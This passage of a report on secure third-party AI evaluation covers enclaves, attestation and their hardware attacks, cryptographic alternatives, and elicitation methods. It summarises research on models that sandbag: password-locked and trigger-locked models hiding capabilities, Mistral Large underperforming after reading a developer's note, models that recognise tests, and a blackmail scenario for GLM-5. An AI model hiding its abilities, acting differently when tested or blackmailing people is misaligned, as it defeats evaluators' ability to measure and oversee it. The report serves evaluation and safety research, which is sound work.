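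Finally, the evaluator could ask for input gradients, for example to identify the words in a prompt that trigger a refusal. The list doesn't include fine-tuning or gradients for the weights, so an evaluator could study the model but not retrain it.

The egress pipeline has to protect both the model and the test, which makes it harder to design than the disclosure review at a statistical agency. If the developer's staff checked every result by hand, they would learn about the test. An answer about how to stabilise a nerve agent reveals most of the question. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on automatic rules beforehand. For a study of lie detection, the enclave could train a probe itself and release only the probe's accuracy, to two decimal places. The developer would know that one number had left the enclave but not which questions produced it. Loose rules might still let a patient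 evaluator reconstruct parts of the model.

Such rules would also limit exploratory work. An evaluator who gets only an accuracy score cannot look through the activations for unexpected patterns. More of the analysis would have to happen inside the enclave, and the evaluator would need to know roughly what to look for before starting.

Tlaie and colleagues describe three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently among the parties, so that more developers might take part. They consider the enclave technology ready for production but say the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested.

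Pour Demain has tried part of the plan on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The trial ran vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's plugin for reading and steering activations, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that this work ran about a third slower in the enclave, which they consider acceptable. They also say the trial demonstrated the access controls from the whitepaper.

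The authors helped with the trial and work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in its success. Still, the trial shows that existing interpretability software can run in an enclave on a very large model. The trial provides less evidence about secrecy. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had to decide whether the controls were good enough to protect weights worth billions of dollars. The account reports running times but no attempt by a hostile evaluator to get secrets past the controls.

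### What attestation can't show

An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show whether it does what its developer claims or whether the test is any good. If the institute's grading program mistakenly counted every refusal as proof that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the enclave would run the faulty program as written and produce a valid report. The report would also carry the same kind of signature whether the test had five questions or 5,000.

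Some proposals would show attested results to the public. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an enclave runs a benchmark and publishes the signed result in a registry, where users can look up whether a model passed. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. Such a registry would make it harder to invent a score, but someone would still have to judge the benchmark, and users might take a valid signature as a sign that the model is safe.

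The developer could also load a different model from the one it sells. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors can use attestation to confirm that they are testing the correct weights, but this holds only if the auditors have a trustworthy fingerprint of those weights to compare against.

Measured boot records programs as they load, so it may also miss later changes. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could wait until the parties have checked the report, then log in and alter the code. Their design therefore disables remote logins, keyboards and screens. They also speculate that if a model under test tampered with its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But startup measurements alone would not detect this tampering, so the enclave would have to keep measuring itself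 during the test.

The scheme also depends on the companies that make the chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia hold the keys that certify genuine hardware, and the lowest layers of the processors' software are closed, so a user can refuse outdated versions but can't inspect the current one. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so the server's operator can't secretly change them to target one evaluator. But a flaw in them would affect everyone who uses that chip.

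Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues mention attacks that read leftover data inside a processor, disturb its operation to cause errors the attacker can exploit, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They argue that these discoveries helped enclaves mature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies shared caches, small stores of recently used data, as a common route for attackers and suggests giving enclaves their own caches.

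Physical attacks are a particular concern because the host has the machine. The 2026 technical report says a cloud provider could not recover the data by inspecting the memory chips. But an attacker may learn a lot by watching how the encrypted data changes. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The processors they studied encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report for an enclave that doesn't exist.

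The choice of host therefore still matters. A successful attack could expose the weights if the evaluator keeps the server, or the test questions if the developer does. The weights may be worth billions and cannot be replaced once they are public, while test questions are usually cheaper to replace. Most developers would presumably insist on their own premises or a cloud provider they trust. An evaluator with very sensitive questions could ask for a neutral site with cameras, seals and guards from both sides, where the enclave would be only one part of the protection.

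Larger models add further risks. The 2026 pilot ran on one GPU, but the most capable models need many. Even if the GPUs encrypt their messages to each other, the timing could reveal something about the model's architecture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers secure evaluation in enclaves feasible within one to four years, but calls it "unclear" how well current chips resist attack and says new chips may be necessary.

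Developers may nevertheless install much of this technology for their own reasons, because an enclave can also protect weights from hackers and dishonest employees. According to the security company Irregular, a RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including nation-states. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving models this way. If a developer already runs its model in enclaves, letting an evaluator use one would cost much less than building a separate facility.

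### Replacing trust in the chip with mathematics

Three cryptographic methods could protect some of the same secrets without relying on a chip maker's enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it would then supply a proof that those weights produced the answer from the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof is stronger evidence than an attestation report because it doesn't depend on hardware keys. However, the developer still sees the prompts, so this method keeps the model secret but not the test.

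Multiparty computation hides both sides' inputs by splitting them into random-looking shares. Suppose that the evaluator's secret is 5 and the developer's is 3, and they want to know only the sum. The evaluator splits 5 into 12 and −7 and sends −7 to the developer. The developer splits 3 into 9 and −6 and sends 9 to the evaluator. The evaluator adds 12 and 9 to get 21, the developer adds −7 and −6 to get −13, and together these give 8. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large number so that a single share reveals nothing.)

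Adding secret numbers is easy, but multiplying two of them requires extra preparation and messages between the parties. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post about tools for third-party audits, says that the computation and communication can be "prohibitively large" and that the parties have to specify the whole calculation formally. Basic versions assume that everyone follows the rules. Stronger versions can detect cheating but need more computation and communication.

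With homomorphic encryption, the developer computes on encrypted data. Suppose the evaluator could send encrypted values of 1 and 2 to the last step of the toy transformer. The developer would multiply them by its weights for "Paris" (2 and 0), add the products and get an encrypted 2. Only the evaluator could decrypt this logit. The developer keeps its weights and doesn't see the questions. However, the encryption doesn't prove that the developer used the right weights, so the evaluator would need a separate proof.

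Homomorphic encryption is slow because each encrypted number is much larger than the original and every operation on it takes more work. It also handles addition and multiplication much better than the other functions in a transformer, so developers often replace those functions with approximations.

| Method | Hides questions from the developer | Hides weights from the evaluator | What it proves | Present cost for a large model |
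|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds | Which software ran | Usually modest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | That the committed weights produced the answer | Very high for the developer, low for the evaluator |
| Multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | Little in basic versions; stronger ones detect cheating | Very high, with heavy network traffic |
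| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Nothing about which weights the developer used | Very high |

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which presents an enclave system for private chat, says other privacy techniques either reduce quality or run several orders of magnitude slower. A thousandfold slowdown would turn a one-hour evaluation into about six weeks. Studying the model's internals would take even longer if the evaluator wanted to run many experiments. Cryptography also can't make a revealing result safe. If both sides agree to release activations, the evaluator gets the same activations whichever method produced them.

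So for now, enclaves are the only one of these options that looks practical for testing a large model in full. Cryptographic methods could still handle smaller jobs in an audit. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether its secret questions appear in the developer's training data. Private set intersection, a form of multiparty computation, can compare the two collections and reveal only the matches. This takes much less computation than running a language model because the computers only compare fingerprints of passages. It would miss reworded questions, but it could catch exact copies before the evaluator spends money on a test that the model was trained on.

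## Which elicitation methods each design can support

An enclave can keep a test secret but still give the evaluator only the model's answers. Answers are enough for some methods of eliciting hidden capabilities but not others, because each method needs particular operations from the host.

### The operations behind each method

Prompting requires only that the evaluator can send text to the model and read its replies. The evaluator can reword the question, add worked examples or sample many answers. Log-probability scoring also requires the log-probability of an answer the evaluator specifies. On a four-choice question, the evaluator can compare the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D to see whether the model nearly picked the right one.

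To train a probe, the evaluator needs activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements. Running a trained probe requires much less access, since the host could run it and return only the score.

To steer a model, an evaluator needs permission to change its activations. Activation patching requires permission to copy activations from one run to another. Replacing one run's activations with another's has the same effect as adding the difference between them, so an interface that lets an evaluator read activations and add vectors at a chosen token supports patching even if it has no patching command.

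Adding noise to the weights sounds like an odd way to find a capability. The idea is that small random changes may break whatever holds the model back before they break the capability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, call the method grey-box because the evaluator has to change the weights but never has to see them. If *E* is a matrix of random numbers, then

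(*W* + *E*)*x* = *Wx* + *Ex*,

so the host could leave *W* alone and add *Ex* to the layer's output. In some of their experiments, Tice and colleagues put the noise in a LoRA adapter, which a host that already serves adapters could copy fairly easily.

Gradient-guided prompt search changes a prompt one token at a time. Every token in the vocabulary has an input vector. If *g* is the gradient of the score at one position in the prompt, replacing the old token there with a new one changes the score by roughly

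(*e*(new) − *e*(old)) · *g*.

The evaluator estimates the effect of substituting each token in the vocabulary, tests the most promising replacements by running the model, keeps the best and repeats. The estimates use the table of input vectors, which is part of the weights. A host that wants to keep the table secret could calculate the estimates itself and return a ranked list of tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both need a way to update the weights or an adapter.

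### Methods against designs

In this table, "limited" means the design supports the method with restrictions, and "no" means the design currently gives the evaluator no way to use it.

| Method | Service that runs researchers' code | Managed fine-tuning job | Low-level training interface | Developer-run programme | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and sampling | Yes | Yes, behind the host's filters | Yes | Yes, sometimes without refusals or filters | Yes, as in both pilots |
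| Log-probability scoring | Yes | Limited: only if the host's API returns them | Yes | Limited: mostly through staff or on site | Limited: both sides must agree to release them |
| Probes | Yes | No: the host returns no activations | No: the host returns no activations | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: release rules may allow only a score |
| Steering | Yes | No: users cannot change activations | No: users cannot change activations | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: so far only on an open model |
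| Activation patching | Yes | No: users cannot copy activations | No: users cannot copy activations | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: both sides must approve the code |
| Noise in the weights | Yes, on copied weights or through activations | No: users cannot set weights | No: the training calls learn an adapter and do not fill one with noise | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: both sides must approve the code |
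| Gradient-guided prompt search | Yes | No: the host returns no gradients for the prompt | No: the gradients go to the adapter | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: planned but not built |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Limited: long runs tie up a shared model | Limited: the host screens the data | Yes | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: missing from the current plan |
| Reinforcement learning | Limited: long runs tie up a shared model | Limited: few models | Yes | Limited: through staff or on site | Limited: missing from the current plan |

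The columns with the most support describe services like NDIF and Tinker, which mostly offer models that anyone can download. The published remote endpoints for closed models support little beyond the first row.

Most of the gaps are missing features that a host could add. A training interface already computes activations and gradients on the host's machines, and the host could add a call that runs a probe or ranks replacement tokens. An enclave could hold a training program as well as a test. For more open-ended work on activations, though, the host would again have to either run outside code or send out the activations. Fine-tuning interfaces do neither, which is why their columns have so many gaps in the middle.

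Other limits would remain even if the evaluator had the weights. Supervised fine-tuning fails if nobody can write a good answer. Reinforcement learning fails if the model never produces one, because there is nothing to reward. Patching needs a prompt on which the model shows the capability, and an evaluator with such a prompt would already know most of what they wanted to find out. A probe for deliberate underperformance needs examples on which the model is certainly trying, and these are hard to find for a model the evaluator doesn't trust.

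### Models with a known hidden capability

To measure how much hidden capability an elicitation method recovers, researchers need a model whose full capability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate a Pythia model with 1 billion. They then used the locked model's score with the password as the ceiling for every method that did without it.

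On tasks with long answers, such as coding and competition maths, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred answers. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer carries less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise. An evaluator with a multiple-choice test might therefore get better results by training on a few worked solutions than on one-letter answers.

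The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, supplied them, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but below their own full performance, however many demonstrations they saw. On a bug-explanation task, the model fell far short of its full performance even with good reference answers, probably because it could not imitate them well. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance if the model's initial answers were passable.

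Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. That was encouraging for evaluators who can't write an example for every dangerous task, but the same approach later failed on a model with a narrower lock.

### Noise in the weights

Tice and colleagues tested the effect of adding noise to eight models, from Phi-3 Mini to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters. They made the models underperform with instructions, password locks or a test environment that rewarded failure. For each test they tried 100 strengths of noise with five random seeds each, which gave about 500 noisy versions of the model, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

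All the models that had underperformed improved. When Phi-3 Medium was told to fail, its best score on school science questions was 10.3 times its starting score, compared with 1.03 times when it wasn't. The difference was much less clear for Llama 3 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge, where the ratios were 1.18 when it was told to fail and 1.07 when it wasn't. A ratio can also be large only because the starting score was close to zero.

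The most realistic case involved Mistral Large. Its instructions were to do its best, but while looking through the test's files it found a developer's note that the company would not deploy a model that did too well at maths. The model then scored 66.6% on 30 primary-school maths problems. Two of the noisy versions scored 100%, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

Luck is a poor explanation for this result, even though picking the best of 500 versions would make almost any method look better. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries. The more serious worry is that the 30 problems are easy. Noise damages all of a model's abilities at once, and Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks may depend on more fragile ones.

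### Auditing games at the UK institute

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, describes a much harder test of these methods. One team built five models, and another had to work out which of them were sandbagging, meaning that they hid what they could do. Two of them were, and the first team had made both by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, called Cedar, underperformed on most tests unless it was given a password, a string of reserved tokens that an ordinary chat interface would probably not let an evaluator type. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and it stopped doing so when the description of its tools used two-space indentation instead of the usual four.

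The other three models were harmless, though two had strange habits meant to attract suspicion. The investigators had all five sets of weights, so they were limited by their rules rather than by an interface. They had 160 person-hours for methods without training or gradients, and then another 80 in which they could fine-tune.

In the first phase, the investigators classified one model out of five correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different system prompts, some sensible and some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less with these prompts than some harmless models did. Oak gained 8 percentage points on the hacking challenges, which was a real clue, but they had no principled way to distinguish it from the gains of harmless models.

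Probes did better than prompting and were the most informative method of the first phase. The investigators trained them to detect whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character, and Cedar's scores were raised on many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, a habit the first team had given to Oak and one harmless model, and the final-layer probe did not work at all on Oak. The investigators distrusted the results, so the probes hardly changed their verdict.

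Fine-tuning raised Cedar's score above the one it got with its password on every test where the investigators tried it. For each test, they trained Cedar repeatedly on one worked solution by a Claude model and kept the version with the largest gain. They ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking example. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak improved by 35 points.

Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so an evaluator who took the 35-point gain as a measure of what the model had been hiding would have greatly overestimated it. Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Choosing the best version by its score on the test itself would also inflate the gains somewhat. As a result, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, even with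 the best method.

This matters less than it seems for a capability evaluation, because an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the higher score but doesn't have to prove that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers for now train models on the task being tested, and treat detecting sandbagging as a separate research problem.

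Training on a different task was less reliable. After training on one science example, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking, because its lock covered only hacking. The same problem would arise with a model that underperformed only on nerve agents if the evaluator refused to train on anything resembling them, or if the host blocked such data.

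The investigators also trained the models not to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, but neither sandbagging model improved, and most scores got worse. Taylor and colleagues say that similar training had worked on locked models in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), but that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the tests. Their study and *The Elicitation Game* agree that fine-tuning on a few examples of the task itself works, and Tice and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* as evidence that fine-tuning also works on sturdier locks than simple passwords.

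Adding noise worked much less well than in the 2024 experiments. On tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, the best noisy version improved the score by 9% on average. On tasks where the models were performing well, the average improvement was 4%, and the two groups overlapped. Models that had only been instructed to fail typically doubled their scores. The earlier results may therefore be due in large part to how shallow that kind of underperformance is.

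After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. The sandbagging models showed features related to errors and hedging. But the top feature for the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, was about refusing unethical requests, so this method could have led to another false accusation. The researchers did not try patching or gradient-guided prompt search.

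The study has limits. It used one team of investigators and two main sandbagging models from the same base model. Those models had also been trained to underperform out of habit. A model that had to reason about when to fail might reveal its sandbagging in its chain of thought, or it might be more resistant to training.

### Steering large models that recognise tests

A model may also perform differently because it recognises a test. Researchers have tried to remove this recognition by steering. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about data types) to its Python code only during evaluations, and a steering vector that made it behave as if it were in ordinary use. This is good evidence that steering can work when the researchers have trained the difference in behaviour into the model themselves.

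Results on other models are less consistent. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering several open-weight reasoning models towards or away from test awareness changed how often they complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the change depended on the model.

In 2026, the UK institute's researchers studied GLM-5, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. They made one steering vector from the difference between texts about evaluation and deployment, and another from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation vector did.

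Anthropic had a clearer result with one of its own models. In a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one steering vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, while random vectors had much smaller effects. The two results may not conflict, because random vectors and a vector about bookshelves are different controls. But they suggest that an evaluator needs many steering runs, with several kinds of control, before drawing a conclusion. An interface that allowed only a few approved vectors would be nearly useless for this.

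These studies measured how models tend to behave, so they provide little evidence about how much hidden skill steering can recover. They do give a reason to want deep access to large models in particular. The institute's researchers also found awareness of being tested in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models, so an evaluator who practised only on small models might never see the problem.

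### Whether prompting is enough

A developer could reasonably object that good prompting and a model that doesn't refuse requests provide most of the gain, and that the rest isn't worth the security risk. Password-locked models are a hard test for this view because their makers train them specifically to ignore prompts. In a trial round with two simpler sandbagging models, Taylor and colleagues' investigators caught one from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after prompting it, and accused no harmless models. The researchers also think today's models probably couldn't sandbag without leaving signs unless someone trained them to, though they offer no strong assurance of this.

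The objection is weaker for the harmless models. Nobody had taught the small reference model to hide anything, yet one worked example added 10 points on some reasoning problems, performance that ordinary prompting had left unused. The failure of anti-refusal training also shows that a model can stop refusing and still underperform, though that result doesn't directly test the helpful-only models that developers give evaluators. None of these studies compares such a model with a fine-tuned one on the same dangerous task.

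Prompting therefore seems a sensible first step for a model with no known reason to underperform, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe. If a developer will add only one operation to an endpoint, the evidence best supports fine-tuning on a few examples of the tested task. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose also add fine-tuning before full access to activations and gradients.

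### A suspicious score in biology

Suppose a new model scores 70% on a chemistry test but only 40% on a biology test of similar difficulty, and the evaluator suspects that it is underperforming on purpose. The biology test has 200 four-choice questions. If the evaluator tries an elicitation method and reruns the test, the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of about five points, treating the runs as independent. A gain of less than about ten points could easily be chance, so a result of no improvement cannot rule out that the model is hiding a small amount of ability.

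With a privileged endpoint, the evaluator could try the helpful-only version, vary the prompts and read the raw reasoning. A line about keeping the score low, like those Mistral Large produced, would be strong evidence of sandbagging. If the evaluator found nothing, that would rule out only careless sandbagging, and Cedar would have passed this test.

A managed fine-tuning job would allow a better test. An expert could write worked solutions to 16 other biology questions, and the evaluator could train the model on these and then repeat the original 200 questions. If the score rose to 65%, the model must have been able to give most of the extra correct answers before training, because it couldn't have learned them from 16 unrelated solutions. Its earlier score might still have been low because of carelessness or confusion about the format instead of deception.

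If the score stayed at 40%, the evaluator would first have to check that the training had worked. The host might have mixed in refusals, or the model might have failed to imitate the expert's style. One check is to use the same service to lock the chemistry skills of a copy of the model behind a password, then see whether 16 worked chemistry solutions unlock them. If they do and the biology score still stays at 40%, the score probably reflects the model's real ability. That conclusion would be less certain if the model hid its skills in a way that was harder to undo than a password lock.

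A low-level training interface would also allow reinforcement learning, which helps when no expert can write the solutions. The evaluator would need open-ended questions, because a model can earn rewards on multiple-choice questions by guessing. If the model answers an open-ended question well 1% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one good answer. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. In nearly every batch, all the attempts would then score zero, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. If training doesn't improve the scores, the model may therefore lack the knowledge, or it may hide it too consistently for this method to find.

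If the model were available on a service like NDIF, the evaluator could compare probe scores on the biology and chemistry tests, steer the model away from test awareness and add noise to the weights. If the model answered correctly when a question looked like a student's homework, the evaluator could also use patching, copying activations from that run into the exam run to find where the two diverge. Clear positive results from several of these methods would be strong evidence of sandbagging. But the probes failed on Oak, and noise gave weak results on both sandbagging models, so the evaluator would still have reason to fine-tune the model if every result were negative.

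An on-site evaluator could in principle do all of this, limited mainly by time. Three researchers working eight-hour days for six days, as in the Hugging Face investigation, have 144 person-hours. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had 240 person-hours for five models and didn't finish. An on-site team with one model and one test might manage the fine-tuning and its checks, but only if it arrived with the solutions written and the code ready.

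An enclave like the ones in the two pilots would let the evaluator do little more than prompt the model, so a flat result would be about as weak as evidence as one from the endpoint. The enclave would, however, rule out one explanation for the low score, because a developer that has never seen the 200 questions can't have trained the model to fail those questions specifically. The developer could still have trained the model to do badly at biology.

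## Latency, throughput and cost of optimization on a remote model

Several elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and gradient-guided prompt search, are forms of optimization, in which a program uses the result of each round to choose what to try next. A prompt search can take hundreds of rounds, and when the model runs on someone else's machines, every round may include network delay and a wait in a queue.

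Latency is the time between sending a request and getting the answer, and throughput is the amount of work the host finishes in an hour. A host with high throughput can still be slow for optimization, because the ability to answer thousands of requests at once helps little when each request depends on the previous answer.

A simple formula gives the total time:

*T* = *N* × (*d* + *q* + *c*) + *D*/*B*

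Here *N* is the number of calls that must run one after another. For each call, *d* is the network delay, *q* the time in the queue and *c* the computing time. *D* is the amount of data that crosses the network, and *B* is the network's bandwidth.

*N* can be much smaller than the number of times the model runs. The 500 noisy versions of a model in the 2024 noise experiments don't depend on each other, so a host with enough GPUs could test them all at once, and *N* would be 1. Prompt search is much harder to run in parallel.

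### A prompt search with 500 steps

Suppose an evaluator runs a gradient-guided prompt search on a model with 70 billion parameters. The search has 500 steps, tests 512 candidate prompts in each step and uses prompts of 100 tokens. It therefore needs 256,000 forward passes. A forward pass takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token, so one candidate needs

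2 × 70 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations,

and the whole search needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸. Calculating the gradients adds less than 1%, since the search needs only one gradient per step.

At 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, the search takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, or 19 minutes on eight GPUs. But each step needs two calls, one to get the gradient and one to score the candidates, and the evaluator can't choose the candidates until the gradient arrives. The search therefore makes 1,000 calls in sequence.

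| Arrangement | Waiting time | Total with 19 minutes of computing |
|---|---|---|
| One second of overhead per call | 17 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 30 seconds of queueing per call | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 39 minutes |
| One working day of staff review per call | 1,000 working days | About four years |
| The whole loop runs on the server after one 30-second wait | 30 seconds | About 19 minutes |

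Staff review is therefore practical only if the staff approve the whole loop in advance.

Running the loop on the host's server makes other users wait instead. If the host handles requests one after another, as NDIF did in 2024, a 19-minute search delays every request queued behind it. The host could limit how long a loop may run or pause it to let shorter requests through, but either choice brings back some of the delay for the researcher running the loop.

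An evaluator who can't run code on the server can still save time, for example by running ten searches from different starting prompts together and putting their requests into the same calls. With 30 seconds of queueing per call, this takes about 11.5 hours instead of 86, because the requests wait in the queue together. No single search finishes sooner, but prompt searches often get stuck, so an evaluator would probably want to run several anyway.

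During training on an interface like Tinker, the user's program can send the request for the adapter update without waiting for the result of the gradient call. If the host accepts both calls at once, the program waits once per step instead of twice. In reinforcement learning, the host can also generate the next batch of answers while it trains on the previous one. Those answers come from a slightly older model, and weighting by the ratio of new to old probabilities partly corrects for this.

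### When to move the data and when to move the code

The last term of the formula, *D*/*B*, can be small in a prompt search. If the model's activations have 8,192 numbers per token, the gradient for a 100-token prompt takes up 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. The scores for 512 candidates take up about a kilobyte.

The amount of data transferred grows quickly if the host sends more than the evaluator needs. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the host returns all the logits for the next token after each candidate, instead of one score. Each step then transfers 131 megabytes, and the whole search transfers 66 gigabytes. At 60 megabytes per second, the download takes 18 minutes, about as long as the computation.

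Activations are larger still. One layer of this width produces 16.4 gigabytes of activations for a million tokens, which would take four and a half minutes to download at the same speed. All 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B produce 1.3 terabytes, which would take six hours. A probe trained on the server is only a millionth the size of its layer's activations.

Downloading may still be worthwhile if the evaluator wants to try hundreds of probes on the same activations, since later experiments need no calls to the host. The evaluator can also discard data on the server first. If the million tokens come from 2,000 texts and the probe needs only the last token of each, the download shrinks to 33 megabytes. The host's limits on outgoing data may still prevent even a download of that size.

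### How fast NDIF is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a private machine that had four H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching on a batch of 32 short prompts, using models from the OPT and Llama families. The table gives some of their results in seconds.

| Model | Private machine: loading | Private machine: each run | NDIF: setup | NDIF: each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
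| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

In the paper's own figures, each run took about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer on NDIF than on a private machine, at every model size. The paper nevertheless claims that remote execution improves running times for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF saved time because the model was already loaded. For Llama 3.1 70B, this saved 43 seconds at the start, but each run took 0.38 seconds longer, so the private machine would catch up after about 114 runs. For OPT 66B, it would catch up after about 27.

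NDIF is therefore faster for a quick experiment but slower for a search that makes 1,000 separate calls. The difference would be only about 6 to 14 minutes, though, and the timings don't include any wait for four H100s to become free on a university cluster.

Sessions avoid most of the extra delay by sending a group of runs to NDIF as one request. One of the paper's code examples uses a single request to train a probe on Llama 3.1 405B for 150 steps, going through five short texts 50 times, two texts at a time.

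Queueing is harder to avoid. In another test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between one and 100 users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The server handled one request at a time, so the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, as expected, and response times became less predictable. The prompts had at most about 24 tokens, so a queue of researchers with long experiments would move much more slowly.

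To compare NDIF with Petals, the team ran private copies of both on a machine with one A6000 GPU and a network speed of about 60 megabytes per second. Petals kept up with NDIF in ordinary use partly because the team had NDIF return the final hidden states, as Petals does, though it could have returned just the next token. Petals was far slower in the patching test, where NDIF calculated the change in the logits on the server and sent back only that.

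By the formula, with 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each on Llama 3.1 8B, Petals would take almost nine seconds to move hidden states back and forth for each layer the researcher edits. On a network ten times as fast, this would take less than one second.

### vLLM-Lens on models with up to a trillion parameters

NDIF's 2024 measurements stop at 70 billion parameters. Published timings for vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's plugin for reading and steering activations, cover much larger models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using machines with four H100s each.

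| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes and seconds | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The probe evaluation took a little over twice as long on Kimi K2.5 as on Gemma 3 27B, although Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters. Most of that speed came from extra hardware, since the Kimi K2.5 run used 18 times as much GPU time. Its total of 71 GPU-minutes is still modest for a probe evaluation on a trillion-parameter model.

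The developers also compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on a single GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B and recorded one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, an interpretability library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

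The vLLM-Lens developers had tuned their plugin on the cluster used for the benchmark, which may have favoured it, and they didn't test NNsight's remote execution. A newer version of NNsight may also have closed some of the gap. In a provisional test, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. Large differences between tools can come from fixable software problems, so a host shouldn't assume that deep access will always be as slow as in an early benchmark.

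### How much an enclave slows things down

An enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which slows some kinds of work much more than others. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that in Pour Demain's trial with GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs, the enclave made ordinary serving 6.7% slower and work that used vLLM-Lens to read activations 33.4% slower.

The difference comes mainly from a shortcut called CUDA Graphs. To produce one token, the main processor normally has to send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions. vLLM records the sequence once, then replays it on the GPU with a single instruction for each new token. vLLM-Lens turns this feature off because its hooks are Python code, which doesn't run during a replay. The main processor then has to send every instruction separately again, and sending each one takes longer inside an enclave.

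McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning the recordings off in ordinary vLLM, without hooks. In their detailed timings, which appear to come from a different model, the enclave slowed vLLM by 11% with recordings and 33% without them. It slowed vLLM-Lens by 38%, so the hooks accounted for only about 5 percentage points.

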